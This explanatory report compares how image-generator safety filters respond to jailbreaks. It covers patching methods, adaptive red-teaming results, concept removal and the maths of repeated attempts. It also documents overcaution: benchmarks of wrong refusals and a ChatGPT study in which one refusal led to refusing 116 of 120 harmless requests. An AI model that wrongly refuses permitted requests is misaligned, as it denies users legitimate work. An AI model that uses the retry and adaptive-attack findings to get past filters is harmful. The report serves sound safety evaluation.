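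The two figures measure different things. A model that renders text and layouts well will score higher on the *FVH-Bench* scale, which partly explains why GPT Image 2 came out worst. Three AI models judged the pictures. They had been told which harm to look for, which may have raised the scores, although they agreed closely with people on a sample of 300 pictures. The low refusal rates don't depend on these judgments, and they suggest that the vendors had put much less effort into filtering this kind of request than into filtering nudity. A vendor could have excellent filters for one category and almost none for another, so an average over both would not show how well either is filtered.

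### Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5

In January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues compared two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*. They used prompts from two published attack methods, 100 per method in each of three categories, and sent each prompt once through the developer interface. They had an AI model, Grok 4 Fast, score the pictures and counted any picture scoring above 0.5 as harmful.

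| Category | Nano Banana Pro, older method | Nano Banana Pro, newer method | Seedream 4.5, older method | Seedream 4.5, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 3% | 25% | 4% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | 2% | 25% | 16% | 19% |
| Hate | 4% | 33% | 23% | 84% |

The report takes the worse result in each of the three categories and averages them, which gives a harmful rate of 27.67% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 38.33% for Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro's lower average comes entirely from its results on hateful pictures. On the newer prompts, Seedream produced about half as much nudity and slightly less violence, though with 100 prompts per category the difference in violence could easily be due to chance.

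The older method is one of the three that scored zero on DALL·E 3 in the White Circle study, and its low rates on Nano Banana Pro are reasonably consistent with that result. The newer method's much higher rates show that a good score against one set of attacks does little to predict the score against the next.

The report's headline "safe" rates, 54% and 19.67%, count only harmless pictures, so a refusal lowers the score. Seedream refused 58% of the newer nudity prompts, which lowered its "safe" rate even though a refusal is not a filter failure. The harmful rates are the better comparison because they don't count refusals against the model.

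A second test used 315 undisguised harmful prompts. Both models refused about 21%. The report's leaderboard gives safe rates of 60% for Nano Banana Pro and 47.94% for Seedream, but its main text and the project page by Ma and colleagues give 52% and 40%, without explanation. The report also defines the safe rate as including refusals but plots refusals separately. If the 52% figure is correct, the share of harmful results for Nano Banana Pro would be 48% if the safe rate includes refusals and about 27% if it does not.

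Most of the authors work at universities or a research institute in China, Australia and the United States. Four list no affiliation, so the report does not show whether they work for a company with a stake in the results. The authors warn that they did not test the safeguards on particular platforms. Someone using the Gemini app might meet extra filters that a developer would not.

The account of the attack test does not compare Grok's scores with human labels, which makes the low figures the least certain. If Grok wrongly flagged 3% of harmless pictures, Nano Banana Pro's 2–4% on the older prompts could be almost entirely false alarms, but Seedream's 84% would barely change.

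## Experiments on how far a fix reaches beyond the reported prompt

No image company appears to have published a test of whether a patch blocks variants that its developers had not seen. Most of the evidence therefore comes from chatbots, whose filters work much like the prompt filter of an image generator. In a few experiments, researchers change the image model itself.

### Seven kinds of patch

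This table lists the main kinds of patch, roughly from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Patch | What it covers | Variants it leaves | Time to ship | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked phrase | Prompts that contain the reported words | Almost any rewording | Minutes to hours | Very little, if the phrase is rare |
| Instruction to the chat model | Requests that the model recognises as the same thing | Requests it doesn't recognise, or refuses only sometimes | Hours to days | Some needless refusals |
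| Prompt filter retrained on reported examples | Close relatives of the reports | Unfamiliar wordings and methods | Under three hours to train and test, sometimes days to release | A few more false positives |
| Prompt filter retrained on generated variants | Wordings that a language model can derive from the reports | New methods, and prompts that name nothing forbidden | About the same | More false positives close to the topic |
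| Stricter output threshold | Forbidden pictures, whatever the prompt | Pictures that the classifier scores very low | Hours, plus testing | Many more harmless pictures blocked |
| Further safety training of the generator | The kind of picture itself | Subjects and wordings far from the training examples | Weeks | Worse harmless pictures |
| Removal of a concept or a product function | Whatever depends on it | Remnants in the training data, or other routes to the same picture | Months for a concept, hours for a function | Loss of legitimate uses |

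The times for retrained filters come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the filters on the company's Claude chatbots. The other times are rough estimates. A vendor can also combine patches, for example by blocking a phrase that is spreading while it trains a better filter.

### Twenty ways to ask for a bicycle

Suppose a service must not draw bicycles, and someone reports that "a two-wheeled pedal machine against a wall" produces one. The vendor's testers write 20 rewordings, four in each of five families:

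- near copies, which change a word or two of the report;
- synonyms, such as "a velocipede";
- translations into other languages;
- scenes that imply a bicycle without mentioning it, such as a sprint finish in the Tour de France;
- edits to an uploaded photograph, such as replacing a woman's scooter with something that has pedals.

They also write a matching harmless prompt for each rewording, such as one for a tricycle, a motorbike or a running race. The counts below are invented but broadly follow the pattern of the real experiments.

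| Patch | Near copies | Synonyms | Translations | Implied scenes | Photo edits | Stopped, of 20 | Harmless partners blocked or spoiled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked phrase | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Instruction to the chat model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Filter retrained on the report | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Filter retrained on generated variants | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
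| Stricter output threshold | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| Safety training of the generator | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| Bicycles removed from the training data | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 7 |
| Photo editing switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Over all 20 rewordings, the filter retrained on the report stops fewer than half as many as a stricter output threshold does. A vendor that tried only near copies would conclude that retraining works better, because the retrained filter stops 4 of 4 near copies and the stricter threshold stops 3 of 4.

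Switching off photo editing stops only four rewordings, but those four are all the rewordings in its family. It would be an excellent response to a report about uploaded photographs, but it would not help with the report in this example.

Patches that fail on different variants also work well together. If the vendor used both the filter retrained on generated variants and the stricter output threshold, about 2 of the 20 rewordings would still produce a bicycle, assuming the two patches' misses were unrelated within each family. Most of these would be implied scenes and photo edits, which the prompt filter does little to block.

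### One report, a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, compared several of these patches on text models. They gave each patch a few successful examples of each of six known methods for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, sometimes only one per method. They then attacked with new requests that used the same methods, and with altered versions of the methods that were not among the examples. They tested GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind the same prompt filter.

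The researchers also had a language model summarise how each reported attack worked and write similar attacks for other forbidden requests, up to 1,000 per method. They could then base the patches on these variants as well as the original reports.

The retrained filter did best. After one example of each attack method, it reduced successful attacks by 99.6% when the method stayed the same and by 93.6% when the method changed. Rules that matched patterns in the text, which are more flexible than blocking a phrase, reduced successful attacks by more than 93% when the method stayed the same, but they lost much more of their effect than the retrained filter did when it changed.

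Most of the retrained filter's advantage came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues trained it on the reported examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and altered methods. With the full set of variants, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time. The pattern rules also improved, but the attack success rate against them only halved.

Without generated variants, an extra instruction to the chatbot outperformed both the pattern rules and the retrained filter. With variants, the instruction barely improved. A vendor that has only one report and needs to act today may therefore do better to add an instruction than to retrain the filter right away, and then to replace the instruction with a filter trained on variants.

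The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. This result is a little optimistic because the researchers measured refusals on a collection of ordinary conversations that also supplied harmless training examples, and because few ordinary conversations come close to a forbidden topic.

The researchers had chosen the altered methods in advance, not in response to the patch. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a vendor makes its repairs may be able to design attacks that get past them. They also point out that fast repair works best when each failure does little harm. A sexualised picture of a real person can do serious harm the first time someone makes it, so a vendor of image generators can rely less on learning from failures.

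Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from outside testers who had been attacking its filters. It sorted the prompts by date and retrained a filter on variants generated from the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a more realistic test, because the later prompts came from people who had kept changing their approach. But the testers had been adapting to the old filter, and nobody attacked the new one. Some later prompts were probably also reworked versions of earlier ones.

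Training the new filter took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although release could take days. So saving time is a poor reason to train a filter only on the reported prompts, at least for a company that already has the tools to generate variants. However, the new filter blocked more harmless material close to the forbidden topic, and false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

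An image company could copy this approach fairly directly for its prompt filter. It would work less well on a prompt like ChatGPT's joke prompt, which named no forbidden subject, because the filter would have to learn the style of the wording. Retraining an output filter is harder still, because the company needs forbidden pictures to train it on, and it cannot lawfully generate sexual images of children at will.

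In June 2026, the same kind of work produced a much narrower fix, or at least one that was measured more narrowly. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Claude Fable 5, a model with strict cybersecurity filters, identify software vulnerabilities, and their report led the US government to restrict the model. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The announcement gives no success rate for variants of the technique, so the 99% corresponds to the near copies in the bicycle example.

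### When testers adapt

Filters tend to look stronger than they are when tested against lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences built for text models.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both kinds of test on one family of filters. The company wrote rules about what its chatbot may discuss, had a language model generate examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges in many languages and styles, and trained the filters on those examples. Of 10,000 generated attacks, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them.

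Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week trying to get past the filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people got detailed answers to all eight, but only on the sixth and seventh days, so a five-day trial would have found no complete success.

Requiring answers to all eight questions is a demanding standard that suits risks where an attacker needs sustained help. An image generator, however, has already failed when it makes one forbidden picture, so the more relevant figure is the 339 people, out of 13,960 who tried the demonstration, who got an acceptable answer to at least one question. Anthropic left the filters unchanged during the week, so the trial measured how well generated variants had prepared them, but not how well Anthropic could patch them.

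Further testing found attacks in which the answer looked harmless unless one also read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by replacing the separate filters with one that reads the request and answer together. The separate filters had 13 serious failures (attacks that worked on more than five of eight questions) in 695,000 attempts, and the new filter had 2 in 226,000.

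The rate fell by about half, but the counts are too small to be convincing. If the two designs were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about one time in four. The two designs also protected different chatbots, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The finished system, which adds a first check on every exchange that needs little computation, had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. According to Anthropic, it requires roughly 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% more for the 2025 version.

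OpenAI made a similar change to its image filters when it began to check uploads and prompts together in Images 2.5. A joint check gives a misleading prompt more chance to influence the verdict on the picture. The text results weakly suggest that the benefit of the extra information outweighs this risk.

### Stricter thresholds and very broad blocks

A stricter output threshold needs no examples of the reported attack. In the White Circle experiment, it stopped the known attacks, but the team's new search still found some working variants.

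Those variants differ in how the picture looks. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, by Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, tested checks on pictures that contained offensive words. One check read the text in the picture and scored it for offensiveness. It caught 91% of such pictures from FLUX but only 50% from SDXL, both open generators. Small spelling errors defeated the check, although people could still recognise the words. In the bicycle example, an image check might similarly miss a bicycle half hidden behind a hedge, whatever the prompt said.

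Anthropic describes a stricter threshold as a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that a filter blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and wider still in biology, where it blocked almost every request at launch. Blocked requests went to a less capable model.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, which reduced these handovers by about 85%. Starting with a broad filter and narrowing it later avoids a period in which variants work, but it disrupts harmless users until the filter is narrowed. After a serious report, an image company could likewise block a whole category of edits while it trains a more precise filter.

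### Training the generator to draw something else

Kumar and colleagues also changed the generators themselves to stop them from drawing offensive words. They paired 437 such words with harmless ones, used 337 pairs for training and held back 100. For each training word, they made two nearly identical pictures, one with the offensive word on a sign or label and one with its harmless partner. They trained the model to produce the harmless picture from the offensive prompt, adjusting only the small part of the model that controls lettering. Spreading the changes more widely had a much weaker effect.

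On Stable Diffusion 3, the closest text in the picture differed from the requested offensive word by an average of 1.8 letters before the training and 5.5 afterwards. So the training carried over to words outside the training set. But it also made the model render harmless words less accurately, with the difference rising from 2.3 letters to 4.3.

People who looked at the pictures noticed the same trade-off:

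| Requested text | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive words | 79% | 27% |
| Misspelled offensive words | 76% | 11% |
| Harmless words | 83% | 55% |

The model had not trained on the misspelled words, yet it did better on them than a blocklist could. But some of the improvement comes from worse lettering. If the training had damaged all words in the same proportion, people would have recognised about 52% of the offensive words afterwards. They recognised 27%, so general damage accounts for roughly half of the fall. This is only approximate, because participants judged the offensive pictures on whether they were unsafe but the harmless ones on whether they were readable.

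Two earlier methods that the researchers adapted did worse because they garbled harmless words almost as much as offensive ones. Violent scenes would also be harder for a vendor to stop than a list of words, because two pictures of the same forbidden subject may have little in common, while a misspelling stays close to the original word.

### Removing a concept from the training data

An image generator should have trouble drawing a subject that is missing from its training data. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual material. Removing only illegal pictures is not enough, because a model can combine subjects that appear in separate training pictures. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have pledged to follow these recommendations.

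Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested how well concept filtering works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways to find children in captioned pictures. In a set of about 10,000 pictures of people, the best method flagged 93.9% of those with a child and 35% of those without.

The researchers estimate that this detector would leave at least 9,800 pictures of children in a training set of 2.3 million pictures. It removed 27% of the set, but they estimate that only about 7% of the set showed children, so roughly three-quarters of the pictures it removed did not. Commercial training sets can contain billions of pictures, and missing 6% of the pictures of children in a set that size would leave millions.

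The researchers then trained generators with and without the filtering. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The filtered models could still produce an image of one within 12 prompts, with high probability. The children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, so the filtering had changed the concept without removing it. Filtering also made it harder to generate some unrelated images, such as playgrounds, or young women when the prompt said "woman" or "mother".

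The figure of 12 comes from small research models and this stand-in, so it does not predict how a commercial generator would behave. It does show that a detector with 94% recall can leave enough examples in the training data for a model to learn from. An output filter with the same recall, by contrast, blocks most of the forbidden pictures a model makes.

Removing a subject completely from the training data seems to work better, but it also rules out far more acceptable pictures. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose makers removed people from its training data and then could not get it to draw a person at all. Few customers of a commercial service would accept that. A narrower filter removed only pictures with high scores for sexual content from Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data, and other researchers later found that the model could still make such pictures.

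Removing a product function is much quicker than retraining a model. OpenAI in effect did this in 2025 with edits to realistic photographs of children. But such a block works only if the system identifies those photographs correctly and the block covers every way of reaching the generator.

### How to test a fix

Before shipping a patch, a vendor should measure how often the failure occurs, using the same prompts and judge it will use afterwards. Without this baseline, the vendor cannot tell how much of the problem the patch removed.

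The test variants should come from families that the vendor left out of the repair. If the bicycle vendor picked 5 of its 20 rewordings at random for the test and trained on the other 15, the training set would almost certainly include examples from every family, and the test would mostly measure how well the filter handles familiar kinds of wording. The vendor would learn more by training on near copies, synonyms and translations and testing on implied scenes and photo edits. Ideally, someone else would write the test prompts, or the person who reported the failure would withhold some working variants until the retest.

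The vendor also needs to test the filter on harmless requests that closely resemble the forbidden ones. Suppose one request in a thousand mentions a tricycle and a new filter wrongly blocks half of these. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, which is easy to overlook, but anyone who sells tricycles would notice immediately. A test with one tricycle request for every bicycle request would find the problem quickly.

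Each important prompt also needs repeated runs. If the reported prompt still works one time in twenty, it takes about 60 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The same arithmetic gives a limit on the failure rate when a test finds nothing. If each attempt has a probability *r* of producing a forbidden picture, then the chance of at least one in *n* independent attempts is

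1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues work out how many prompts someone would need from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials, which is (1 − *r*)ⁿ when the failure rate is *r*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result is called the *rule of three*. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

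The limit depends on the trials being independent. Twenty prompts sent 15 times each also make 300 trials, but if each prompt either always works or never does, the tester has learned about only 20 prompts, and the limit is about 14%. For a fixed number of attempts, it is therefore better to send many different prompts once each and repeat only the reported prompt and a few close variants.

Errors by the judge change the limit too. If the judge detects only 80% of forbidden pictures, no detections in 300 trials put the rate of forbidden pictures below about 1.25% instead of 1%. The judge can also flag allowed pictures, so people should check every flagged picture before concluding that the patch has failed.

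The limit also applies only to the population of prompts that the tester sampled. If the bicycle vendor sends 150 prompts from each of its two held-back families, implied scenes and photo edits, and gets no bicycle, it can claim a rate below about 1% for an even mixture of the two and below 2% for either alone. The test gives no limit for a sixth family that nobody has thought of. An adaptive tester will look for that family, so the vendor should also have adaptive testers attack the patched product, for longer than the five days that Anthropic's filters lasted.

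## Measurements of harmless requests that filters block

Harmless requests far outnumber forbidden ones, so even a filter with a small false positive rate blocks many harmless requests. This is one reason for a vendor not to make every filter stricter, even though doing so could stop many more variants.

### One right block in eleven

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them for forbidden images. Its safety stack has a recall of 96%, about what OpenAI measured for Images 2.0 in standard mode, and an assumed false positive rate of 1%. The stack blocks 960 of the forbidden requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about one in eleven blocked requests was for a forbidden image.

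The share of blocks that are wrong depends heavily on how common forbidden requests are, which outsiders don't know. If 10,000 of the million requests were forbidden, the same filters would correctly block 9,600 requests and wrongly block 9,900.

Adding filters adds wrong blocks as well as right ones. Suppose the vendor installs another filter, which catches half of the 40 forbidden requests that still get through and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of the existing filters. It stops 20 more forbidden requests and about 9,890 more harmless ones. Recall rises from 96% to 98%, but now only one block in 21 is right. In general, if two filters with false positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ make unrelated mistakes,

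combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

which for small rates is roughly their sum.

A per-pattern patch looks more attractive. It might stop only 5 of the 40 remaining requests, but if it blocks only 3 harmless requests, hardly anyone will complain.

OpenAI measured this effect in 2025 by testing its GPT-4o image tool with and without the chat model's refusals. The first two rows below use prompts from outside testers, and the last uses prompts meant to reflect real use.

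| Prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Wrong refusals, filters only | Wrong refusals, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, abuse and hate | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Realistic use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

For violence, abuse and hate, the extra layer removed almost half of the unsafe output but more than doubled the wrong refusals. On the realistic prompts, wrong refusals stayed below 1%, presumably because few of those prompts came close to a forbidden subject.

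### The OVERT benchmark

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the first large test of wrong refusals by image generators. They used a language model to write prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as one for James Bond's driving record, and kept those that another model tended to refuse. The result was 4,600 prompts in nine categories. They also wrote 1,785 harmful counterparts. They tested five products, using a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts for four of them and 900 for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT.

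| Harmless prompts refused | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, developer interface | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0% | 7.5% | 88.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Sexual content | 68.0% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
| Violence | 32.5% | 15.0% | 34.0% | 86.5% | 1.5% |
| Illegal activities | 48.0% | 42.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 1.5% |
| Self-harm | 18.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 4.0% |
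| Copyright | 9.5% | 5.5% | 47.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| All nine categories | 29.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% | 35.9% | 2.0% |
| *Harmful prompts handled safely* | 57.5% | 67.4% | 82.5% | 62.2% | 19.5% |

These rates come from borderline prompts, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused almost nothing, and a panel of three AI judges rated 10.8% of its results for the "harmless" prompts as harmful. That share is too small to explain a refusal rate of 51.7%.

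Safer generators tended to wrongly refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and wrong refusals. But DALL·E 3, used through the developer interface, handled harmful prompts more safely than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its language-model text filter. FLUX1.1 Pro relied on a check of the finished picture, which they think explains why it refused so many harmless violent scenes and so few prompts about copyright.

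In the illegal activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, a gap too large to be due to chance. A stricter threshold doesn't fix a filter that tends to rate harmless requests as riskier than harmful ones.

The researchers also used a language model to reword harmless prompts to avoid refusals. In ChatGPT, refusals of harmless prompts about illegal activities fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewordings kept the original meaning. Many users would therefore have received a picture of something they hadn't asked for, which would count as a success if only refusals were measured.

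### Newer products

The products in *OVERT* are now old, and their successors differ widely in how often they return no picture. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 1,831 prompts, three times each, to several generators for *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a study of stereotypes. The prompts describe everyday scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of the requests, while Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%.

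Nano Banana 2's missing pictures were mostly for prompts in the race, religion and profession categories, which suggests a filter that reacts to the topic. Technical faults would probably be spread evenly across categories. The extra blocking did not make the product safer in every respect, since Nano Banana 2 also produced confirmed nudity for more prompts than GPT Image 2 did in the White Circle test. Nudity and these topics may have separate filters, though.

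GPT Image 2 has also refused a harmless request. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive stories, it refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. This was a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Most tests send each prompt in a fresh conversation, so they can miss the larger problem of harmless requests being refused after an earlier refusal. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) opened 30 ChatGPT conversations by uploading a watermarked photograph and asking for the text to be removed. ChatGPT correctly refused. DeVilling then asked in each conversation for four unrelated pictures, including a kitchen and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests, though it still wrote code when asked. It refused none of the 40 requests in ten control conversations.

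The experiment covers one interface on one day in November 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. The effect was so large that the small sample hardly matters. If other blocks have the same effect, one false positive early in a conversation could cause many more. A rate per request measured in fresh conversations would then understate how often the filters block harmless requests.

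### Whose requests suffer

*OVERT* sorts its prompts by type of harm, so it gives no separate rates for medicine, news, art or sex education. In its sexual content category, the four products with substantial filters refused between 34% and 68% of harmless prompts. This suggests that illustrators of health material had trouble generating images in 2025, though that is an inference from results for the whole category.

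Chatbots show a different pattern. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found the most wrong refusals on hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history or politics (13.3%). Only 3.3% were wrong refusals on illegal activities, where the image generators did badly. The correlation between safety and wrong refusals was 0.836, almost as strong as in *OVERT*.

Topics such as hate and discrimination matter most to the people targeted. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, cites earlier research in which moderation made chatbots less useful to minority comedians because it suppressed material by and about them. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, argues that auditors should count refusals as an outcome. Many audits discard refusals as missing data and examine only the content a system produced. In the Nano Banana 2 test, such an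 audit would have ignored a fifth of the requests.

### Removing horses and losing donkeys

Training a generator to forget a subject produces no refusals, but it can spoil harmless pictures of similar things. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) compared 13 removal methods on Stable Diffusion. For example, after training the model to forget horses, they asked it for a donkey and also tried prompts that only implied a horse, such as a jockey at a racetrack.

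No method did well at both blocking the removed subject and preserving related ones. With STEREO, the most thorough method, the removed subject returned for 3.5% of indirect prompts, but the score for preserving related subjects was 18 out of 100. A gentler method scored 85 for preservation, but the subject returned 24.5% of the time. STEREO did the most damage where the removed subject overlapped most with related ones. Its preservation score was 32 after it removed castles and 2 after it removed dogs.

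Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, some damage is unavoidable:

*γ* ≥ *κ*(1 − *ε*) / *L*

Here *κ* is the share of the removed subject's region in the model's internal activity that overlaps with other subjects' regions. *ε* is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the removed subject, *L* limits how much a given change in internal activity can alter the image, and *γ* bounds the average disturbance to other subjects. If *κ* is above zero, removing a subject completely (*ε* = 0) must disturb at least one other subject. The theorem describes disturbance inside the model, so it doesn't predict how much worse images of donkeys will look.

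The same thing happens with subjects that vendors forbid, not just with stand-ins such as horses. In *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested a model whose makers had edited it to avoid violence, among other things. When the researchers asked for a chef slicing meat, the knife and the meat disappeared. A request for a child on a red floor produced a dog, perhaps because the model associates red with blood.

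Vice and colleagues then measured how far three editing methods moved different subjects towards the meaningless result of an empty prompt. On average, harmful subjects moved 13–18% closer and related harmless phrases, such as "burning desire", moved 14–18% closer, so the editing affected both almost equally. The researchers were promoting a method that leaves the model unedited, so it scores zero on this measure by definition.

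Smaller examples appear throughout this research. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), removing "red car" also affected red buses, and in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), removing Van Gogh also affected Picasso. *HOSE* (2026), a method designed to spare other subjects, still made unrelated subjects harder to generate when it was used to remove the tench, a fish.

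### When vendors loosen their filters

The best-documented loosening of image filters is OpenAI's in March 2025. OpenAI replaced DALL·E's ban on public figures with narrower rules and an opt-out, and allowed hateful symbols in educational or neutral contexts. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* as a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm. She also argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create. The Decoder suggested competition as another possible motive, since rivals such as xAI imposed fewer restrictions.

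The DALL·E rules belonged to an older product, so this was not a clean example of a vendor tightening its filters after an incident and then relaxing them. Anthropic's biology filter for Fable 5 is a better example, but it checks text.

Companies can tighten filters without announcing it. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports users' complaints that Google's Gemini app began refusing harmless creative writing and a question about document formatting after an update in late August 2026. The release notes mentioned no change to the filters. The source is an anonymous blog that collects complaints about AI, and people rarely post about requests that went through, so this is weak evidence of how much changed.

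### How strict should the filters be?

People who favour strict filters point out that letting through a forbidden picture can do far more harm than blocking a harmless request. A wrongly blocked user usually loses a few minutes, but a person shown in a sexualised deepfake may never get rid of it. In the example of a million requests, the stack wrongly blocks about ten requests for each one it rightly blocks, so it is worth having if one forbidden picture is worse than ten failed requests.

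Deciding on a patch requires the ratio for the added filter alone, rather than that average. In the same example, the added filter blocks almost 500 harmless requests for each further forbidden one it stops. Many people would accept that to prevent one sexual image of a child, but far fewer would accept it to prevent one image of an excessively bloody car crash.

Critics of strict filters argue that blocking harmless requests affects some users more than others, and that refused users go elsewhere. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least for differences between topics. A user can ignore one odd refusal a year, but rewording a prompt is little help when the subject itself triggers the filter.

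There is much less evidence that users leave for other generators. invideo, a company that sells video tools, describes a film team that sent Grok the shots that OpenAI's and Google's models had refused, including shots of dead characters and distressed teenagers. In *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) reports a complaint about Grok to the US Federal Trade Commission from a user who wanted no censorship at all. Neither case shows how many people switch. Switching is easy, though, because anyone with a suitable computer can run Stable Diffusion 3.5. That model refused 2% of the harmless *OVERT* prompts and handled only about a fifth of the harmful ones safely.

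People who want forbidden images can also switch to other tools, so a strict filter probably prevents less harm overall than its number of correct blocks suggests. But many people will make sexualised images when a popular product makes it easy, as they did with Grok in January, and some of them would surely not have installed special software to do it.

How strict a filter should be therefore depends on the category. Sexual images of children justify a very low threshold for blocking, because the harm is extreme and few legitimate requests resemble requests for them. The threshold is harder to set for violence, hate and politics, since journalists, teachers and artists have good reasons to ask for pictures that resemble the forbidden ones. Sexualised pictures of real people fall in between. The harm is severe, but it is often impossible to tell from the request whether the person agreed,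 and a stricter threshold does not change that.

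## What theory says a filter can and cannot guarantee

A user can get past a filter that fails only 1% of the time by trying again after each refusal. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula that limits a patch's failure rate. Sunburst's rate of unsafe pictures in OpenAI's September test was 1.09%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 attempts, about 42% in 50, and about 95% in 273. At 20 seconds per attempt, 273 attempts take about an hour and a half.

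### Why real attempts are not independent

The 1.09% is an average over many prompts. It doesn't show whether every prompt works occasionally or a few prompts work all the time. These three imaginary products have the same average:

| How the 1.09% arises | One random prompt, sent 50 times | 50 random prompts, sent once each | Each attempt with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1.09% of the time | 42% | 42% | 1.09% |
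| 2% of prompts work half the time, the rest about once in 1,100 tries | 6% | 42% | 50% |
| 1.09% of prompts always work, the rest never | 1.09% | 42% | 100% |

For a user who keeps resending one prompt, the formula usually overstates the chance of success. Most such users will have picked a prompt that rarely works, so repeating it gains them little. Earlier refusals can also lower the chance of later success, as they did in DeVilling's ChatGPT conversations.

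For an adaptive tester, by contrast, the formula underestimates the chance of success. If each refusal helps the tester raise the next attempt's chance by a tenth, from 1.09% to 1.20% and so on, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 47%, compared with 20% under the formula's constant 1.09%. Once the tester has found a prompt that works, the last column of the table matters more than the average, and other people can use the prompt without repeating the search.

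### Averages and worst cases

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that prompt *x* gets a forbidden picture to the user. A vendor can make two quite different claims about it:

- **An average claim:** over a stated population of prompts, the mean of *f*(*x*) is at most some small number *ε*.
- **A universal claim:** *f*(*x*) is at most *ε* for every possible prompt.

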